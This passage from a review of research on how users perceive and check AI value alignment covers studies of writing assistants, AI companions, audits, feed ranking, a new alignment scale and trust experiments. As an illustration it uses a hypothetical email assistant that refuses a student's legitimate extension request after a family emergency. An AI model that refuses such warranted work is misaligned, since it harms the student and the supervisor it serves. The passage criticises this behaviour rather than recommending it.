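| AI values | 39 | Saw the AI's values | 0.238 | 7.7% |
| Survey, then AI values | 34 | Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 0.297 | 6.5% |
| Comparison | 36 | Answered the survey, then saw both sets of values | 0.322 | 6.5% |

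The AI-written share is the fraction of characters in the final text that came from suggestions. It was about 20% below the baseline on average across the three groups that saw the AI's values, and 35% below in the group that saw them first. Only the 35% difference was statistically significant. The share was lower in the group that saw the values first for both Indians (0.357, compared with 0.510 in the baseline group) and Americans (0.113, compared with 0.219). None of the three groups accepted significantly fewer suggestions than the baseline group.

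The significant result is less secure than its p-value (below 0.01) suggests. Gao and colleagues report 156 degrees of freedom for a comparison between groups of 40 and 39 people. One score per person would allow at most 77, while counting two texts per person separately would give 156, so the test seems to have treated each person's two texts as independent. They probably aren't, because someone who accepts many suggestions in one text is likely to do so in the next.

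If the two shares correlated at 0.5 across people, the t statistic would fall from 2.54 to about 2.07. The p-value would rise to about 0.02, above the 0.0167 threshold the researchers used to allow for three comparisons. An overall test of the four groups also found no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.127).

A larger problem is that the baseline group answered the values survey before writing, whereas the group that began by seeing the AI's values answered it after writing. The difference between them could therefore come from the chart, the survey or both. A fairer test of the chart compares the baseline with the group that answered the survey and then saw the AI's values. The share was 0.364 in the baseline and 0.297 in that group, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.114).

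In Gao and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's values did not consistently make people's writing more individual. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, texts on the same topic averaged 0.462 in the group that saw the AI's values first and 0.531 in the baseline group. By the researchers' coding, 60% of the first group's responses about food, festivals and public figures contained personal detail, compared with 39% at baseline. But texts in the other two groups were more alike than at baseline, averaging 0.581 and 0.596.

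The chart was also a poor guide to the suggestions. GPT-4o classified whether each of the 21,557 suggestions supported, contradicted or was neutral towards each displayed answer. For 13 of the 15 answers, more than 85% of the suggestions were neutral. The exceptions were leisure, which 35% of suggestions supported, and family, which 30% supported. Fewer than 1% of the suggestions contradicted any given answer.

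Participants who relied less on the AI were therefore probably not reacting to conflicts between its suggestions and their values. They may have become more cautious after a reminder that an AI's output can reflect values. Showing another group a chart of invented values would help test this, because a similar drop in reliance would mean that the chart's accuracy hardly matters. The experiment also did not measure whether the finished text fit the writer's values better, which is the more important outcome for a value check.

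### Why the side-by-side chart did no better

Gao and colleagues expected the comparison to reduce reliance the most, since it would make differences easier to see, but it reduced reliance the least. The gap between the comparison group and the group that saw only the AI's values could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that comparisons are worse.

The researchers suggest that placing the AI's answers beside a person's own may have made the AI seem more human and therefore more trustworthy. Participants may also have found the bars too simple, or seen no connection between survey answers and an essay about food. For this task, the lack of connection seems more plausible, because it is hard to see how a preference for freedom over security should affect such an essay. The study did not ask participants how they interpreted the chart, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

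Alternatively, a comparison may reassure some people and warn others. A participant who shared the AI's high ratings for family and friends would have seen several matching bars. Under the salient value similarity model, this person would trust the AI more, and someone with very different answers would trust it less. The two effects could cancel out in a group average.

One of the study's results fits this account. Among people who saw the AI's values, those whose own answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly when the difference concerned social values. But everyone saw the same AI answers, so the size of the difference also reflects how unusual a person's values were. People whose values are far from GPT-4o's might use fewer of its suggestions even without seeing a chart. The researchers had the baseline group's survey answers but left them out of this analysis. If the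 relationship were equally strong in that group, the chart could not explain it.

A better experiment would vary the survey and the display separately and make the suggestions express the values on the chart. It should also compare people who closely match the AI with people who don't. Until someone runs such an experiment, designers have little reason to show a user all 15 comparisons. Pointing out the one or two differences relevant to the text she is writing would make more sense.

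### Correcting the system in conversation

A user who spots a mismatch often has no setting to change and can only argue with the system. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied how people argue with AI companions, chatbots that many users treat as friends or partners. They analysed 77 posts complaining about discriminatory statements and interviewed 20 experienced users for one to two hours each. During the interviews, participants also talked with biased companions, tried to correct them, and described their thoughts as they did so.

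The researchers identified seven strategies people try, including gentle persuasion and expressing anger, but a strategy that feels effective may change only the next reply. A companion might apologise after an angry message and make a similar remark the following week. To find out whether a correction has lasted, the user could raise the same subject in a new conversation without mentioning the earlier argument.

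Arzberger and colleagues asked what people would want to do if they had more than a text box. They recruited 12 researchers from several disciplines through personal academic networks. For two weeks before the workshops, participants kept diaries of times when a language model's response did not fit the situation. Each then attended one of four workshops of about three hours, where participants discussed which values had been at risk and designed ways to respond.

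Some entries described plain errors, such as invented sources and broken code. Others involved values more directly. One participant asked for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. Another got advice to include people in the middle of a mental health crisis in a study of lived experience. Participants who tried to correct the model mostly rewrote their prompts, added examples or started a new chat. Others did not want to learn how to write better prompts.

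Workshop participants imagined a much wider range of controls. One proposed a world map showing where an answer's evidence came from, with a compass to shift the focus elsewhere. Others suggested sliders for trading one value against another, a guide to when the model was worth using, and daily limits on its use. Arzberger and colleagues used these ideas to describe four roles, which could also apply to the thesis supervisor.

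| Role | Purpose | What the supervisor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | Adjust the model's behaviour | Give hardship more weight in deadline decisions |
| Sensemaker | Understand how the model interprets a situation | Check which facts led it to refuse |
| Boundary setter | Decide when not to use it | Keep all requests that mention illness or bereavement for herself |
| Community steward | Help to set shared norms for its use | Agree with colleagues on which emails need human review |

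Setting a boundary is probably the safest of these options for serious requests. A rule that sends certain emails straight to the supervisor leaves the model out of the decision, whereas a new instruction about hardship works only if the model interprets it correctly. The rule could still miss a request that contains no obvious keyword, so it should cover a broad category of emails.

The workshops produced ideas for controls, but no evidence that the controls work. Several proposals left out how the control would change the model, and participants often struggled to connect a bad response to a value and then to an interface feature. Arzberger and colleagues warn that controls may be only for show if the system cannot change its behaviour in response. They also caution against making users responsible for problems that developers should fix. Someone who adopted an email assistant to save time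 may reasonably refuse to spend an hour a week correcting it.

### Auditing many outputs

Users who correct one reply at a time can't easily tell an isolated mistake from a pattern. In an end-user audit, people without technical training examine a system's behaviour across a large set of cases. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this called IndieLabel, which was tried on a widely used model that rates how toxic online comments are.

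Because judging thousands of comments by hand would take too long, the user labels a small number, and software predicts her labels for the rest from the judgements of other people who labelled the same data. This method, called collaborative filtering, also lets a film service predict a viewer's ratings from those of viewers with similar tastes. The tool then shows her the topics on which her predicted labels differ most from the model's. She looks through the likely errors, collects examples and writes a report.

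Seventeen non-technical participants used the tool and found problems that experts had already identified, along with some that had received less attention. For instance, the model missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. These results suggest that users can contribute knowledge that professional auditors lack, although 17 people are too few to estimate how often they would.

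Predicted labels make an audit practical, but they can be wrong about an individual. A user with unusual values may need the audit most, yet her judgements are harder to predict from other people's. She should therefore confirm the important examples herself before reporting them. A university department could use the same approach for email assistants if several supervisors judged a shared set of invented requests. Each supervisor could then see where the assistant was likely to depart from her own decisions, without labelling hundreds of emails.

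### Re-ranking a social media feed

Users depend on someone else to act on an audit report. They have more direct control when a system only selects from existing material, as in a social media feed. Platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), users instead set weights on Schwartz's basic values, and the algorithm ranks posts by those weights.

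A weighted sum like the one used to check the thesis email would do this, with the user's chosen weights in place of her centred scores. Suppose a user gives benevolence a weight of 2 and power a weight of −1. A post about neighbours helping after a flood might score 3 for benevolence and 0 for power, giving a weighted total of 6, so it would move up the feed. A post celebrating the humiliation of a rival might score 0 for benevolence and 3 for power, giving a total of −3, so it would move down.

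In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people used the controls to create feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from the feeds that engagement ranking produced. These experiments are more direct evidence of user control than the workshop proposals, because participants changed a working system and could see the result.

However, a feed is an easier case than an email assistant. A badly ranked post wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, and she can adjust the weights and look again, whereas an email assistant's refusal may harm a student before the supervisor sees it. Re-ranking also cannot show the reader a value that none of the available posts express, and errors in labelling the posts will carry over into their order.

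Someone who values achievement in her own life may not want to read about other people's promotions all day. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' controls allow for this because she chooses the values she wants her feed to express. A designer should therefore use a stored value profile only as a starting point for the settings.

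## Measuring whether users perceive a match

People who study a chart of an assistant's priorities or re-rank their own feeds form an impression of how well the system fits their values. Researchers have to measure that impression to tell whether a display changed it or whether it leads to trust. Until October 2026, they had no validated questionnaire for AI systems in general, so they borrowed questionnaires from other fields or wrote their own.

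### Earlier measures

The salient value similarity model came with a short questionnaire, which Siegrist and colleagues developed for institutions that manage hazards. Respondents rate how far an agency shares their values, goals and opinions. Only a few words need changing to ask about AI. Mehrotra and colleagues used the questionnaire for five AI agents that advised people on rescuing a hostage. Each agent's advice expressed a different pair of the participant's ten Schwartz values, from the two most important to the two least important. Participants rated the agents with the second and third pairs as more similar to themselves than the agent with the top pair, which should have seemed the most similar.

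Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that during a rescue, security matters more than self-direction, even to people who usually rank self-direction higher. Participants may also have read unintended values into the advice. The ratings can't show whether either explanation is right, because they record only how similar an agent seemed, not which values the participant had in mind. Yokoi and Nakayachi, who studied medical AI, also had to improve their questions for checking whether participants had noticed the intended similarity.

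Other researchers used only single questions. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports a study in which 24 students moved a slider between saving health and saving time before each of three missions. After searching each site, they moved another slider to show how much they trusted the agent advising them. Sliders take seconds, so people can answer after every trial. But the preference slider didn't measure whether students thought the agent shared their preference.

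Hegemann and colleagues list several creative tools whose designers asked users how well the output fit their creative intent. That question makes little sense for other systems, such as cars. They also describe Liu and colleagues' validated scale for AI companions, which covers agreement with the user's opinions, emotional responsiveness and a similar communication style. Those qualities may be what people want from a companion, but an email assistant could have all three and still refuse the student with the family emergency.

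The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit gives a fuller picture than any of these methods, but it requires a two-hour interview with each person. In these interviews, Yun and colleagues learned things that a rating would miss. For example, participants most readily accepted an AI speaking for them when it matched both what they would say and how strongly they would say it.

### Why incomparable measures were a problem

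Suppose a design tool scored 4.1 out of 5 for fitting users' creative intent in one study, and an AI travel agent scored 5.2 out of 7 for sharing users' values in another. Putting both scores on the same scale would not show which system people found better aligned, because the two groups answered different questions.

Noise in a measure also weakens its correlation with everything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

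If perceived alignment and trust truly correlate at 0.7 and the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.63 in a study whose alignment questionnaire is equally reliable, but 0.47 in a study whose alignment questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5. Someone comparing the two studies might wrongly conclude that values mattered less in the second. Researchers who ask a single question once cannot estimate its reliability, so they cannot correct the correlation for measurement error.

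A poor measure can also make the link to trust look stronger than it is. If a team measures alignment by asking "Would you be happy to let this system act for you?", the answers will correlate with trust because that is almost a question about trust. Hegemann and colleagues complain that nobody could tell whether the measures in use captured alignment or a related idea such as trust.

An established questionnaire can have hidden problems too. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most. They had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate it with the questionnaire. Its designers had intended the items to measure one thing, but the answers fell into two groups, trust and distrust.

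### From 1,429 items to 13

Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale from items that other researchers had used. In July 2026, they used ten search terms, such as "teaming", "cooperation" and "value alignment", to find questionnaires about people and AI, and then narrowed down the results.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collect items from 79 publications | 1,429 |
| Remove repeats and items unrelated to alignment | 384 |
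| Remove items tied to one kind of interaction or use | 274 |
| Keep items that seven experts rated relevant on average | 106 |
| Analyse answers from 518 people | 15 |
| Check the result on 259 new people | 13 |

Before removing any items, the researchers reworded them to suit any system, for instance by replacing a product's name with "this system". They did most of this with the help of a language model. The seven experts read a definition of perceived value alignment and rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the researchers kept items that averaged above 2.5. Four of the experts considered themselves experts in AI alignment, and four in building scales.

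About 600 people in the United States and the United Kingdom then each watched or read one of six scenarios and rated all 106 items. The scenarios included a photo editor, a self-driving car and a medical robot that enforced its purchaser's health goals against the user's will. After removing careless answers, Hegemann and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Each group may reflect one underlying impression, or factor.

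Two standard rules suggested six or eight factors, but the researchers kept only two because, on a plot, the amount each factor explained dropped sharply after the second. This was a judgement call, though a common one when a large pool contains many similar items. They then discarded 32 items that were too weakly related to either factor and 56 that were related to both or not clearly related to one. Removing these items makes the two factors easy to interpret, but also makes them look more separate than they may be in users' minds.

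**Value understanding** is the user's impression that the system understands what matters to them. It is measured with eight items, such as one saying that the system "can put itself in my shoes". **Value manifestation** is the user's impression that the system's actions reflect what matters to them. Its five items all describe failures, such as the system having "led me away from what I wanted", so disagreeing with them indicates a good match.

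### Scoring and interpretation

Users answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer reverses each manifestation answer x by taking 6 − x, averages the items within each factor, and then averages the two factors:

total = (understanding + manifestation) / 2

Suppose the thesis supervisor's answers to the five manifestation items average 2. Reversing them gives a manifestation score of 4. If her understanding items average 3, her total is the mean of the two scores, 3.5. Averaging all 13 items would instead give 3.38, because more of them are about understanding. A scorer who forgot the reversal would get a total of 2.5, which would make a fairly satisfied user look dissatisfied.

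The scale does not yet have norms (typical scores from a large population), so it is unclear whether 3.5 is a good score. Hegemann and colleagues recommend using the scale only for comparisons, such as between two versions of an assistant or before and after an update. They also recommend reporting the factor scores, because a colleague who gave the assistant 3 for manifestation and 4 for understanding would have the same total as the supervisor.

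A high score for understanding and a low score for manifestation could mean that the system can identify what the user wants but is unable or not permitted to do it. The assistant might tell the supervisor that a family emergency deserves an exception, then refuse the student because it cannot change deadlines. A designer would first check its permissions. But an assistant that had only learned to talk about care would get the same scores, and giving it more permissions could make matters worse.

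When manifestation is high and understanding is low, the system acts acceptably without showing that it recognised what mattered. The assistant might grant the extension and record only "exception made". Explaining its reasons or asking first could help. Some products may not need a remedy, since few people expect a spam filter to understand them.

### Reliability and validity

Answers within each factor agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding. Hegemann and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer twice because, they argued, perceived alignment depends on the interaction and is not a stable trait. But asking people to rate the same recording again a few days later would have shown how much scores vary when the system has not changed.

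In the validation study, 225 people also filled in questionnaires about trust, how creepy the system seemed, and how inclined they generally were to engage with technology. The table shows how each factor correlated with those answers.

| | Manifestation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, total | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Perceived reliability and competence (part of trust) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Perceived creepiness | −0.54 | −0.45 |
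| Inclination to engage with technology | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Perceived alignment scores rise with trust but are not identical to it, and they depend little on whether someone enjoys technology. This is roughly how such a measure should behave. The correlations do not show that perceived alignment causes trust, because each person answered all the questions in one sitting about one scenario.

Hegemann and colleagues also tested whether scores on the scale differed between better-aligned and worse-aligned systems. In one comparison, some participants saw a self-driving car wait carefully before turning left across traffic, and others saw one take a risk. In the other, a travel agent received a request for a budget trip to London. One version planned a trip to London in England, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The analysis included 658 people across both comparisons.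 The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| | Manifestation | Understanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful car compared with risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Right London compared with wrong London | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.81 means that a random viewer of the careful car would give a higher manifestation score than a random viewer of the risky car about 72% of the time. For understanding scores, the figure is about 57%. The gap makes sense because the videos changed what the car did and gave viewers little sign of what it understood.

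A short form with three items per factor has totals that correlate at 0.96 with those of the full scale. This correlation is inflated because the short form's items are part of the full scale and the researchers chose and tested them on the same people. The short form also did not detect a significant difference in understanding between the two cars. It is convenient for repeated use in a product, and Hegemann and colleagues suggest training AI systems on its scores. But a study about understanding should use all eight items.

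### Values or competence

The AI travel agent picked London, Ontario, by mistake, and a human agent who shared all the user's values could have misread the request too. Ignoring the budget is closer to a clash of values, but participants saw both faults together. The risky car is similarly ambiguous, because viewers could blame poor driving or a preference for speed over safety.

The items make this confusion more likely. Three of the five manifestation items come from a study by Hegemann and others of a creative design tool, and the other two come from a questionnaire on how drivers cooperate with vehicles. A user could agree that "the outcome mismatched what I had aimed for" after any software error. The item that the system "prefers a different outcome than I do" fits a conflict of values much better. None of the 13 items contains the word "value". That may help people who have no clear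 idea of their own values, but the researchers still have to show that the answers concern values at all.

Risk researchers have long separated value similarity from performance. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003) bases trust on the former and confidence on the latter. Manifestation seems to cover some of both. Hegemann and colleagues estimated that, without measurement noise, it would correlate at 0.76 with perceived reliability and competence. This is below their 0.85 limit for calling two measures distinct, but it implies that the two share more than half of their variance.

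By the same estimate, understanding was more closely related than manifestation to four of the six parts of the trust questionnaire, including beliefs about the developers' intentions (0.58 against 0.48). Manifestation was more closely related to the other two, reliability and predictability. Understanding may therefore be closer to what risk researchers call trust, and manifestation to what they call confidence.

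Some of the overlap with reliability could come from the scenarios, because the worse version of each system was both less competent and less aligned. A better test would vary competence and alignment separately. For example, one email assistant could refuse the student's extension request in an error-free message, while another could grant it but get the new date wrong. If users gave both the same manifestation score, the scale would not be distinguishing a conflict of values from a mistake. Until then, researchers who use the scale to predict trust should also measure perceived competence and control for it.

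### One-sided wording

All the manifestation items are worded negatively and all the understanding items positively, so the two factors may partly reflect how people respond to each kind of wording. The 15-item version had one positive manifestation item, about whether the user can influence the system's decisions. The researchers removed it because it was only weakly related to the other manifestation items in the new sample. The weak relationship may have been due to the item's content, since being able to influence a system is different from being satisfied with it. But removing the item left no way to separate the effect of content from the effect of wording.

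This matters most for the mixed patterns. Someone who tends to agree with any statement might average 4 on every item. After the reversal, she would score 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, as if she thought the system understood her but failed to act on that understanding. Someone who tends to disagree would show the opposite pattern. Both would get a total of 3, so these habits affect the total much less than they affect the difference between the factors. Hegemann and colleagues removed people who gave long runs of identical answers, which catches only the extreme cases.

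Scharowski and Brühlmann faced a related question when their items split, and argued that trust and distrust really are distinct. It is plausible that understanding and manifestation are distinct too, and the scenarios did affect the two factors differently. Adding items such as "The outcome matched what I wanted" and "This system misses what matters to me" to the scale could test this. For now, a designer who finds a mixed pattern should ask a few users why they answered that way before rebuilding anything.

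### Where the scale has yet to be tried

All of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short videos or texts about a system in use. The people who watched the travel agent had not asked for a cheap trip to London, and those who watched the car turn were not in it, so they had to imagine being the user when they rated whether the system understood how its actions affected "me". The researchers also did not record participants' own values, so the comparisons show that people notice worse behaviour, but not whether scores depend on how well a system fits a particular person's values. A stronger study would have two people with opposite priorities use the same assistant and check whether their scores differ in the expected direction.

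Real use would also change which of an assistant's decisions users have seen. Hegemann and colleagues argue that perceived alignment complements measures of single tasks because it generalises to situations that nobody has tested. A user's impression may well extend to those situations, but it can be wrong about them. After a month of routine refusals that she agreed with, the supervisor would probably rate the assistant highly, but her rating would not be evidence of how it handles a bereavement.

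Answers to several of the items about understanding also depend on what people believe about machines. These items include statements that the system "understands things as a human would" and that it and the user have similar identities. A user who thinks no software understands anything would score every assistant low, however well it served her. Her scores would still help compare two assistants, but they couldn't be meaningfully compared with a less sceptical user's.

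Only English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have taken the questionnaire. People elsewhere may expect different things of an agent or use the answer scale differently, so a lower average in another country would not show that an assistant fits its users less well.

Hegemann and colleagues also did not compare their scale with the value similarity questionnaire from risk research. Giving both to the same people would take little effort and would show whether people who think a system shares their values also think it understands and acts on them. Without that comparison, researchers cannot safely combine results from the new scale with those from earlier experiments on trust.

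## Whether a perceived match makes people trust AI more

Hegemann and colleagues found that people who thought a system fit their values also tended to trust it. This correlation has at least three possible explanations, so a designer can't conclude from it alone that a better match would make users trust a system more.

People may trust an AI more because they think it shares their values, as the salient value similarity model predicts. For example, a thesis supervisor who sees that her AI assistant weighs hardship against rules as she does may become comfortable letting it write to her students. The trust may also come first. If a colleague she respects recommended the assistant, she may assume that it shares her values. A third possibility is that competence creates both impressions, so that an assistant that always gets names and dates right seems more trustworthy and more like-minded.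 Impressions of ability do seem to affect impressions of values. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that people expected an AI to be more moral if researchers had described it as more intelligent.

Improving the match alone will raise trust only if the match is a cause of trust. A study's design determines whether it can establish causation.

| What the researchers do | Could earlier trust explain the link? | Could competence explain it? |
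|---|---|---|
| Ask people to rate a system's similarity and their trust in it | Yes | Yes |
| Decide at random whether the system matches each person | No | Yes, if the matching version also gives better advice |
| Decide the match at random and keep the quality of advice the same | No | Only if the match makes the system look more capable |
| Vary the match and the quality of advice separately | No | No, because the researchers can compare the two effects |

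If a perceived match makes a system look more capable than it is, the match still increases trust, but partly because users misjudge the system's ability. That should worry a designer who wants trust to be deserved.

### Five advisers in a hostage rescue

In the hostage experiment, 89 people aged 22 to 32 rated how similar five AI agents' values seemed to their own and how much they trusted each agent. The agents designed to be most similar did not seem so to participants, so Mehrotra and colleagues compared trust with the similarity ratings instead of the values they had assigned. Participants tended to trust agents more when they rated them as more similar. Kendall's tau was 0.46, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Perceived similarity accounted for 31% of the variance in trust. Predictions of trust based on similarity were typically off by 0.98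 points on the five-point scale, compared with about 1.18 for guessing the average every time.

Without the assigned values, the study is correlational. Participants rated similarity and trust one after the other, so either impression could have influenced the other.

The analysis also pooled 436 ratings as if each came from a different person. If one participant gives all five agents a 4 for both similarity and trust, and another gives them all a 2 for both, their ten pairs of ratings correlate perfectly even though neither participant distinguished between the agents. Some of the reported correlation may therefore come from differences between generous and harsh raters. Mehrotra and colleagues published their data, so anyone could check this by subtracting each participant's averages before correlating the ratings.

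The participants' final choices are better evidence that perceived similarity and trust are linked in one person's judgements. When they had to pick an agent to take into the building, more than 72% chose the one they had ranked highest on value similarity and trust. With five agents, a random choice would have matched about 20% of the time. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42% gave reasons related to shared values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

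Mehrotra and colleagues did not measure perceived competence because all the agents reported finding traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. But the rest of their advice differed, and some agents' advice probably suited a rescue better than others'. An agent that promoted pleasure to someone about to confront a kidnapper may have seemed incompetent as well as unlike the participant.

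### Shared policies and moral rules

In two studies of medical AI, with 165 and 139 participants, Yokoi and Nakayachi asked people to read imagined situations in which a human or an AI either shared or didn't share their policy on treatment. In both studies, a shared policy generally raised trust in the AI, as it did in humans, though people trusted the AI less than humans overall. Because the researchers decided when the policies matched, earlier trust can't explain the result. Perceived competence still might, because a patient may think that anyone who favours the same treatment as her has good medical judgement.

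Moral dilemmas reduce this problem, since people can disagree about them without either side being incompetent. Yokoi and Nakayachi used dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a driver can save several people only by deliberately harming someone else. The driver was either a human or a self-driving car, and either shared the participant's moral belief or did not. In the first experiment, with 128 people, sharing the belief that one should promote the greater good strongly raised trust in the car. In two further experiments, with 71 and 196 people, they found no statistical evidence that sharing the belief that deliberate harm is wrong affected trust.

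Yokoi and Nakayachi initially concluded that the effect depends on which values a car shares with people. But when they repeated the test online with 609 people in 2021, both kinds of similarity raised trust. The earlier experiments may have been too small. Comparing two halves of a group of 196 people reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, while a group of 609 lowers that threshold to about 0.23. It now seems more likely that either kind of similarity raises trust than that only one does.

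In the earlier work, people who rejected deliberate harm trusted a car less than a human driver, even when both did exactly what those people would have done. The follow-up examined why. Participants recognised that the car could not feel sympathy for potential victims, and a statistical analysis linked this belief to lower trust. The link is only correlational, because the researchers measured the belief but did not vary it. Still, it is a plausible reason why matching someone's decision might not be enough. A person who refuses to sacrifice a bystander usually does so out of concern for the bystander, and people may doubt that a car has that concern.

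Some values also affect how much people trust an adviser, whether or not they share those values. Myers and Everett (2025) found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust advisers who recommend whatever does the most good overall. According to Digital Journal, advisers who kept to moral rules earned more trust, especially in dilemmas involving direct harm. This is consistent with the car experiments, because an adviser can be unpopular on average and still be trusted more by people who agree with it. A test of similarity should therefore show the same adviser to people on both sides of a question. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people trusted it because they agreed with it or because its values appeal to almost everyone.

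### What else a similar adviser shares

In *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, Verberne, Ham and Midden put 111 people in a driving simulator with a virtual driver that either resembled them in several ways or did not. People trusted the similar driver more, both before and after it drove. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for the difference in trust before the drive. Because the driver's similarities were combined, the study gives little information about the effect of any one of them.

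The similar driver shared the participant's goals, but it also had a face that resembled the participant's and mimicked the participant's behaviour. Any of these similarities could have produced the extra trust, and shared goals alone may have had no effect. Separating the effects would require testing drivers that share only the participant's goals, and others that match the participant's face and behaviour but not the goals. The result is still useful to designers of assistants with a face or a voice, because such features may make an assistant seem like-minded when it isn't.

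### Choosing between two labelled advisers

*Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) compares AI advisers with human ones. In its first experiment, 145 people aged 18 to 27 read statements on social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one open to change. About half read that both advisers were AI, and the rest read that both were human. Participants picked the adviser whose views were closer to their own. They then considered dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, and said how willing they would be to consult each adviser and whose advice they would follow.

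In the second experiment, 116 people each saw charts comparing their scores on the ten Schwartz values with those of two advisers. Only one adviser's scores were close to the participant's. This time, some questions were about facts and others were about values. The table shows how strongly people preferred the similar adviser, as Cohen's d, where 0 means no preference.

| | AI advisers | Human advisers |
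|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: willingness to consult | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 1: willingness to follow advice | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Experiment 2: willingness to consult | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2: willingness to follow advice | 1.63 | 1.60 |

These are large effects by the usual standards, but the method probably inflates them. To measure willingness to follow advice, Li and Xu made people choose one of the two advisers and rate their certainty from 1 to 4. The rating counted as positive if they chose the similar adviser and negative if they chose the other. Nobody could score 0, so even people who barely cared were scored as preferring one adviser. Cohen's d divides the average score by how much the scores vary, so it can be very large when nearly everyone has the same slight preference.

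The two advisers also differed only in a labelled chart, so participants had no other reason to prefer one and could easily guess the purpose of the study. A real user choosing an email assistant would also know its price, its speed and what her colleagues think of it, and a match in values might then matter much less. Li and Xu excluded people who gave contradictory answers or misjudged which adviser was more similar, but this removed at most six people across both experiments. A more serious weakness of the first experiment is that answers were only weakly consistent across the three subject areas (Cronbach's alpha of 0.50), although the pattern was the same in each area.

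Li and Xu found that similarity mattered less for AI advisers than for human ones on questions of value, but they found no significant difference on questions of fact. This contrast was clear for following advice (p = 0.006) but borderline for consulting an adviser (p = 0.053). Li and Xu suggest that questions of value remind people that an AI has no genuine values, though they did not test this explanation. If the result holds up, people give less weight to an AI's values in the cases where those values should matter most.

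The preference for the similar adviser was not significantly weaker on factual questions. This is also odd, because sharing someone's values is a weak reason to expect her to be right about facts, and under the salient value similarity model, only values relevant to the case should count. Participants may have taken shared values as a sign of general good sense, which would mean that the match affected their preference partly by making the adviser seem more competent.

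### Opinions and politics in conversation

Recent experiments let people talk with a chatbot instead of reading about one. The most informative is *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and measured each person's opinion on one of five subjects, such as taxing the rich more or setting quotas for women in leadership. Each participant then discussed the subject with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly instructed GPT-5 to argue for or against it and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

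People trusted the chatbot more when it shared their opinion. An increase of one standard deviation in agreement went with about a fifth of a standard deviation more trust (standardised effect 0.218). This held whether the chatbot argued for or against, so the result does not come from one side being more appealing. The random assignment also rules out trust having come first.

An effect of this size accounts for about 5% of the variance in trust, far less than the 31% in the hostage experiment. The figures measure different things, since Mehrotra and colleagues related two impressions that the same person reported within minutes, while Eder and colleagues related trust to how well the opinions really matched. But the gap suggests that a strong correlation between perceived similarity and trust is a poor guide to how much trust a designer could gain by changing a system's opinions.

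Sharing a personality with a chatbot did not make people trust it more. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. So not every similarity between a user and a chatbot increases trust.

Agreement also raised the chatbot's perceived competence by 0.19, nearly as much as it raised trust. The same model argued both sides, so any real difference in ability was probably small. People may have trusted the chatbot because they agreed with it and then rated it as more competent, or they may have seen it as more competent because they agreed with it and then trusted it more. Participants gave all their ratings at the end, so the experiment cannot show which happened.

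To help test whether people respond mainly to shared values, researchers could use a questionnaire that measures moral trust separately from performance trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses one with six items for moral trust, such as integrity and goodwill, and four for performance trust, such as capability and dependability. If shared values matter most, agreement should raise moral trust more than performance trust. Researchers could also show participants a record of each chatbot's past accuracy and vary it independently of the chatbot's opinion.

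Participants rated a chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed, so their ratings were a poor measure of how much the chatbot had influenced them. This is partly because people who already agree have less reason to change their minds, though only 3% of participants had no room left to move on the scale.

People can also hold the same opinion because of different values. Two people may both oppose quotas for women in leadership, one because she thinks they are unfair to men and the other because he prefers tradition. A chatbot that agrees with both about quotas might share the values of only one. And five minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, participants' average trust in a chatbot rose over the weeks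 before it began trying to influence them, so familiarity alone may change the ratings.

### Party labels and political verdicts

People who agree on an issue often belong to the same political party, so it is hard to tell whether they respond to the agreement or to the shared party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Their 1,983 American participants, all Democrats or Republicans, discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party or the other. The study randomly assigned both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. The table shows how satisfied people were with the conversation, compared with those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party.

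| | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | 0 (baseline) | −0.80 |
| Other party | −0.28 | −0.71 |

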